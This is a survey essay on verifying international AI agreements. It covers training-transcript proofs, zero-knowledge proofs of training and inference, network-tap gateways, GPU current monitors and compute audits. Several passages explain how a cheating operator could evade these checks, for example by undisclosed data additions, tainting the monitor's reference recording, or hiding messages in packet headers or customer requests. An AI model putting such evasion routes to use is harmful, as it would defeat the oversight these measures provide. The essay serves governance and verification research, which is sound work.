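The system adds three kinds of overhead: the time chips lose while saving snapshots and checkpoints, the storage for transcripts, and the computing time on the trusted cluster. A single checkpoint may take up terabytes. The Prover also has to keep transcripts of small runs, since without one nobody can tell whether a shard came from a small run or a large one. Shavit expects the overhead to grow in proportion to the Prover's total computation, and remarks that developers would accept 1% much more readily than 20%. On a $100 million training run, those figures would be $1 million and $20 million. Low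 overhead also matters politically, because the history of arms control suggests that very strict verification can make states less willing to comply.

### The first experiments

In 2023, Choi and colleagues, including Shavit, tested checks that need less computation. They studied a slightly narrower problem, Proof-of-Training-Data, in which the Verifier has to confirm the data but not the settings. They also let the Verifier see everything, and relied on something like the trusted cluster to protect confidentiality.

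Their version of the commitment derives the random seed from the data:

$$s=\mathrm{hash}\big(\mathrm{hash}(d_1)\circ \mathrm{hash}(d_2)\circ\cdots\circ \mathrm{hash}(d_a)\circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here *d*₁ to *d<sub>a</sub>* are the items of training data, ∘ joins strings end to end, and *s*<sub>rand</sub> is a short number that lets the Prover repeat an experiment with a different seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the Prover later changes a single character in the declared dataset, the formula gives an unrelated order, which won't fit the checkpoints.

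To check that fit with little compute, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model predicts text a little better just after training on it. They measure this advantage as the model's average error on text held out of training, minus its error on the text in question. In a genuine record, the average advantage for each segment's data peaks at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. Checkpoints that the Prover has made up don't show this pattern. The Verifier only has to run the model on a sample of the data, which takes about a third as much compute as training on the same sample.

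In their main experiments, they trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Testing 1% of the data was enough to expose invented checkpoints. It also distinguished segments the model had trained on in full from segments where the Prover had secretly skipped as little as 5% of the data.

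Undeclared extra data are harder to find, because the Verifier can't test the model on text it doesn't know about. When the researchers added 5% more data to one segment as computer code, or 50% more as web text, the memorisation test didn't detect the addition. However, the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and a rerun confirmed the discrepancy. A modest addition to a few segments would still go undetected. This hardly matters for a limit on FLOPs, but such an addition could break a rule against training on cyberattack code.

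The new tests added 1.3% to the compute used for training, close to Shavit's lower figure. This excludes reruns, and rerunning one of the 18 segments would add another 5.6%. The experiments were also tiny. By the usual approximation, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, nearly 90,000 times fewer than Chinchilla. The memorisation effect did become clearer as models grew to one billion parameters, though it seemed weaker towards the end of training.

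### Removing the noise

In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh worked on removing hardware noise from reruns. By 2026, for some kinds of training, the main question was how much overhead this added. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) puts the overhead of making training repeat exactly, bit for bit, at 1.6 to 8.2% for a Llama model with seven billion parameters on eight H100s. Exact repetition would let the Verifier set the tolerance to zero and compare hashes. It is harder to achieve when developers split individual layers of a large model across several chips. The existing settings that make the chips' exchanges repeatable then reduce the bandwidth between them by 64 to 89%, and the custom software that might avoid this loss is still only a design.

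### Proofs without a trusted cluster

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. If developers could produce one for a whole training run, the Verifier wouldn't need to rerun anything, and the two sides wouldn't need a trusted cluster. In 2023 Shavit proposed them only for small jobs, such as proving the distance between two checkpoints.

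Cryptographic proofs of training are still far from practical for whole runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. One system needs about 250 seconds to prove a single step of a light form of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving a million such steps one after another would take almost eight years. Existing systems also replace the chips' floating-point arithmetic with arithmetic that suits the cryptography, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed.

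Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only random samples of the run. The developer would commit to the settings, data and starting weights, and publish hashes of intermediate results during training, while a separate device recorded the traffic between machines. They estimate that the changes to training would add 2 to 10% overhead for a model with 405 billion parameters, not counting the work of producing the proofs, and that a working prototype would take about three years to build. Their design is for the first, largest phase of training and doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They list 13 open problems.

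Other papers prove narrower claims. *ZKPROV* (2025) presents a zero-knowledge method for proving which dataset a language model was trained on, without disclosing private information. A developer could use it to show that approved data went in. Showing compliance with a ban on certain data is harder, because it requires evidence that nothing else went in. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that proofs of the full training process take too much computation to be practical. Their method instead has the developer prove how well the finished, committed model scores on chosen text, so the computation needed doesn't depend on how long training took. For the parts of the computation they cover, this takes 41 to 59 seconds with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds with 13 billion. A Verifier could use this approach for a rule about what a model can do, but not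 for one about FLOPs or training methods.

The biggest recent advance is in proving inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that the model produced a given response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The tests used Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the overhead was about 72 times per chip across runs and 94 times at the heaviest load. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify.

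FlashProve does not prove training, which *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) calls arguably the more demanding thing to verify. A proof of training would also have to cover the error calculations and weight updates. FlashProve saves work by committing to the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes, and reusing that commitment for roughly 16 million requests. In training, the weights change at every step, so a developer couldn't reuse the commitment in the same way.

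## What later researchers kept, replaced and disputed

Shavit's problem list has grown into a small research field, AI verification, with its own workshops, companies and funders. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) name three works that set the field's agenda. All three are long surveys, and their author lists overlap. Aaron Scher co-wrote the first and, with 26 others, the second, while Miles Brundage contributed to the second and third.

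### Three agendas

The earliest of the later works covered here is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute first released in 2024. It keeps Shavit's weight logging and Proof-of-Training-Transcript in a longer list of mechanisms. Its additions include a limit on the bandwidth between chips. Shavit wanted to record large training runs, but this limit makes them impractical, so there is less to log.

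In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues begin by asking which agreements states could verify, and argue that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on the answer. They also describe two approaches to verifiable confidential computing, in which the Verifier learns that a computation followed the rules without seeing the computation itself. They keep Shavit's idea of committing to evidence now and opening it later, but apply it to the traffic of a whole cluster of chips, inside what they call a digital perimeter.

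The survey by Baker and colleagues is the most useful of the three for an engineer. It draws on 18 expert interviews and covers only uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. It divides the Verifier's task into four sub-goals, two for what the Prover declares and two for what the Prover leaves out. Shavit's design had a method for each:

| Sub-goal | What the Verifier must establish | Shavit's method | Later alternatives |
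|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared models and outputs came about as claimed | Partial reruns of training transcripts | Proofs or recomputation of inference |
| 1B | Declared models, data and code have the required properties | Tests on the trusted cluster | Automated review of code |
| 2A | Known data centres do nothing undeclared | Weight logs and chip inspections | Network taps and power sensors |
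| 2B | There are no hidden data centres or large scattered stocks of chips | The chip directory | Intelligence work, whistleblowers, interviews |

A weight snapshot serves both sub-goals, 1A and 2A, because the same log shows that a chip held a model and helps identify the training run. Separating the sub-goals lets a researcher replace the log without changing the transcript.

Baker and colleagues propose replacing Shavit's single chain of guarantees with six layers of verification, each of which could verify compliance by itself if fully built: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They call the layers largely independent, but this slightly overstates the independence of the taps and the sensors, since the analysis for both relies on trusted clusters that still have to be built.

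The layers that rely on people are closest to ready. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology, but how well it works depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every engineering difficulty they identified, but they expect that states could evade the technical layers until research has advanced substantially.

### Why researchers moved off the chip

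Shavit's log is trustworthy only if the chip that writes it is, and somebody may have tampered with the chip during design or manufacture. A software update can't repair that damage. Rivals would need assurance about each other's suppliers, but a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

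The chips already in data centres are a more immediate problem. Baker and colleagues warn that an on-chip scheme might require replacing the insecure ones. Some taps and sensors could go onto existing hardware, and their makers could design them for security alone, but they would give a less direct view of the chips' activity. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

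### Hashing everything that enters or leaves

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device for sub-goal 2A that sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It works in four steps:

1. The device intercepts each packet of data and rewrites its timing and the free fields in its header, where a sender could hide a message. The random values for this come from a protocol to which both sides contribute, so neither controls them.
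2. It hashes the contents of the packet and sends the Verifier only the hash.
3. The Prover stores the contents.
4. Later the Verifier picks some of the hashes. The Prover must take the matching contents to a secure facility, which reruns the computation and checks whether the declared work explains the traffic.

This design has no processor that both sides must trust. A passive splitter on the line that carries hashes to the Verifier diverts part of the light into a second fibre. The Prover can read every hash on that fibre and confirm that nothing else is leaving, but cannot interfere with what the Verifier receives. The splitter has no software, so it gives both sides far less to distrust than a processor would.

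If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the Verifier challenges *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With 3,200 challenges, the Verifier has a 96% chance of catching a Prover who misreports 0.1% of the records, however much traffic there is. But 0.1% of a very large data centre's traffic is still a lot of data, so a Verifier who cares about the absolute amount would need a bigger sample.

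The gateway exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway is meant to keep the results of forbidden computation from leaving the building unnoticed, but it doesn't prevent the computation itself. Catching those results also requires physical monitoring for other connections and a way to rerun the work precisely. Information could still be hidden in the contents of customers' incoming requests. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how such taps could fit into a complete system in which the two sides need to trust only analog parts that both can inspect.

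### Listening to the current

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a simpler kind of evidence, the current drawn by a GPU (most AI chips are GPUs). Kimpson measured the current during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference, using a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that senses current from outside the cable.

Kimpson fitted a model to the current during permitted work only, meaning idling and inference, and had it flag anything that looked different. A conventional classifier would need examples of forbidden work, and a cheat could depart from those examples. Kimpson's model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, the operator alternated hidden training with declared inference, and the model caught all 188 episodes with a median delay of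 three seconds. Ansari had noted that tests against a deceptive operator were missing, and Kimpson's tests begin to supply them.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One event is too few to estimate a rate, but if each of 100,000 chips raised false alarms that often, the Verifier would receive more than 11,000 an hour. A real system would have to combine readings or wait for repeated alarms, and either could make short violations harder to catch.

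The reference recording is a more serious weakness. When it contained no idle time, the failure was obvious because the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the declared idling. But if the operator trained a model during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training while raising no alarm on declared work, and the Verifier would see nothing wrong. Measuring from outside would therefore still require someone the Verifier trusts to supervise the recording on the day of installation.

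Kimpson also addresses a narrower question than Shavit. A Verifier can use Kimpson's test to detect that a chip is training when it should not be, but not to determine how large the run is or which data it uses.

### Are large training runs the right target?

Shavit assumed that dangerous abilities come from large training runs. In February 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that laws based on this assumption might soon lose their force, because pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, seemed to be reaching its limits and companies were turning to "reasoning" at the time of use. The claim about pretraining now looks wrong. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe an OpenAI graph that shows pretraining results improving remarkably fast over the past year or so. The claim about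 reasoning holds up better, because abilities now also come from computation that a limit on pretraining doesn't cover.

Using more computation to run a model (inference) has mixed effects on governance. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that if each copy of a model needs a hundred times as much computation, the developer can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips, so a new model would have less immediate impact. But rules would also have to cover the deployed system, and the tools for that are weak against states. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 mechanisms for governing inference. Fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running its own models.

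Reinforcement learning makes training hard to distinguish from use, because most of the computation goes into generating the model's attempts at a task, which is inference. A Verifier who sees a data centre running mostly inference therefore can't conclude that nobody is training a model there.

Research is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them with less than the equivalent of eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOPs in total. By Shavit's simplified formula, finding a single run of that size among the world's chips would take about 1.5 billion inspections a year, or roughly 76 for every H100-equivalent, which is more than any inspectorate could carry out.

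Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations show their value only at scale. Testing those innovations takes more chips, which makes the researchers easier to detect. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that cover people as well as machines, including whistleblowers, resident auditors and automated code reviews. The relevant researchers probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, which is few enough to monitor. Monitoring becomes harder as AI systems take over the research, because anyone can copy those systems.

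Limits on training runs are still useful, but compliance with them can't show that a state's AI systems have stopped getting better.

### Inference first

One response to these difficulties is to ban training temporarily and limit monitored chips to running approved models. Verification starts this way in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and verified training comes later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the scenario as a year-by-year account of what happens if the United States makes only good choices from now on.

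The order makes practical sense because companies could go on serving customers during a pause, and the Verifier would only have to decide whether a training run was taking place, not whether it was acceptable. Inference also needs much less communication than training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the high-speed links between server racks at about 400 gigabytes a second and the incoming text for a rack serving customers at about 20 kilobytes a second, a difference of 20 million times. A Verifier could cut the fast links, restrict the slow ones and recompute a sample of the outputs. Proofs of inference such as FlashProve could eventually replace some of the recomputation.

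Reinforcement learning weakens this case, because much of it can continue under restrictions on communication. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that existing prototypes would probably be ineffective and that it is an open question whether anyone could install a reliable version quickly. In a later note, its author is more optimistic about some of the stricter measures.

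On 1 December 2026, Lui cautioned against concentrating all or most technical and political effort on inference-only verification, but did not call it useless or recommend going straight to training verification. The choice affects what states can agree on, because inference-only checks suit a complete pause in training, while checks on training would let some of it continue within agreed limits. If researchers develop only the inference checks, negotiators who want a limit on FLOPs will have no way to verify it. Reinforcement learning is difficult for both approaches because it resembles permitted inference when training is banned, and its transcripts are hard to check when training is allowed.

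### Auditing a company's compute

In November 2026 two proposals sought to account for everything a company does with its chips, rather than a single training run. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that if only training runs were delayed, better algorithms would accumulate unused. Developers could then make a sudden leap when training resumed, or a rival could steal the improvements in the meantime.

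Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a procedure in which a company logs every job with its GPU-hours, its user and other details such as the model or code involved. The company converts different chips to a common unit, then sorts the jobs into those that could make AI more capable and those that couldn't. It might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. In their example, a company spends 66% of its compute on improving capabilities if it isn't slowing down, and 20% if it is. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning count as internal inference, and are included in the capabilities total if they are used to improve a model. Sorting jobs by purpose therefore handles the blurred line between training and inference better than measuring only "training" would.

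The difficult part is sorting capabilities work from other work. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work, and they consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown. They estimate that with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have a margin of 60,000 H100s, which at full speed could complete about 19 runs of 10²⁶ FLOPs in a year. Such an audit could show that a company had cut its research by two thirds, but it couldn't replace a limit on individual runs.

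OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another target, a common limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In Shavit's terms, this is a rule about a benchmark score. Larsen and colleagues think it would help, but less than other ways of slowing down, partly because developers could game the measure.

### Political objections

The most familiar objection to a pause is that a rival won't stop. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President JD Vance, who doubted whether the United States could pause when China might carry on. This is an argument for verification as much as against a pause, since verification would let each side see whether the other had stopped. Preparing for verification has some support. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity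 to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the US use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that politics is the only real obstacle to a slowdown. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the leading companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, code and computing records. This would need little new technology, but it gives up Shavit's requirement that the Prover keep its secrets, and states may value those secrets more than the agreement. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, takes a sensible middle position. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres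 reopen, making a treaty cheaper and so more likely.

Arms control offers precedents for intrusive inspection, though some are less encouraging than they look. Treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other with its own intelligence tools and forbade interference. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any facility at short notice, with no right of refusal, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so. The right may have deterred violations, or states may have found it too confrontational to use. An AI treaty that depended on surprise inspections would face the same uncertainty. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about how fast states can act, and point to the superpowers' cooperation after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

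*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that *Plan A* explains how governments would see all uses of compute but contains no procedures for making decisions together. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns about what would happen if the deal collapsed. The plan would pause software progress from about 2030 while the world's compute grew a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so after a collapse developers would have far more hardware with which to race. Better verification offers little protection against a state that leaves openly, so the remedy would have to be a limit on the number of chips.

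Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. They suggest restricting it to large-scale compute and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

### Ways into the work

Newcomers to the field no longer have to start from Shavit's list. Baker and colleagues publish a table of challenges sorted by layer and by type of expertise. For example, a computer scientist could work on using the traffic between chips to check that a cluster ran only its declared work, and a hardware engineer could work on sensors or tamper-proof enclosures. In it they also call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to break the proposals. *Plan A* has a page for people who want to get involved, and it suggests further work, including building the capacity to convert data centres to inference only. *Notes on software based compute usage verification*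 gives a contact for people interested in its problems.

Fellowships have produced some of the work described above. Cankaya and a co-author list MATS, the mentoring programme, among their affiliations, and FlashProve's team included members of two Anthropic fellowship programmes. Companies also contribute. Amodo, an engineering firm, publishes its case for the field, and has an interest in demand for the verification technology it builds.

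On 17 May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted over 100 researchers and engineers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* in San Francisco, alongside a major computer security conference. Topics included zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation and analog sensors. The organisers' event page lists funders among the participants, and the workshop's cover image includes the logo of Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Scher presented the paper on research restrictions at a different workshop, on technical AI governance, at the machine-learning conference ICML in Seoul. David (in Somerville) recommends 80,000 Hours' October 2026 interview with Tom Milton as an introduction.
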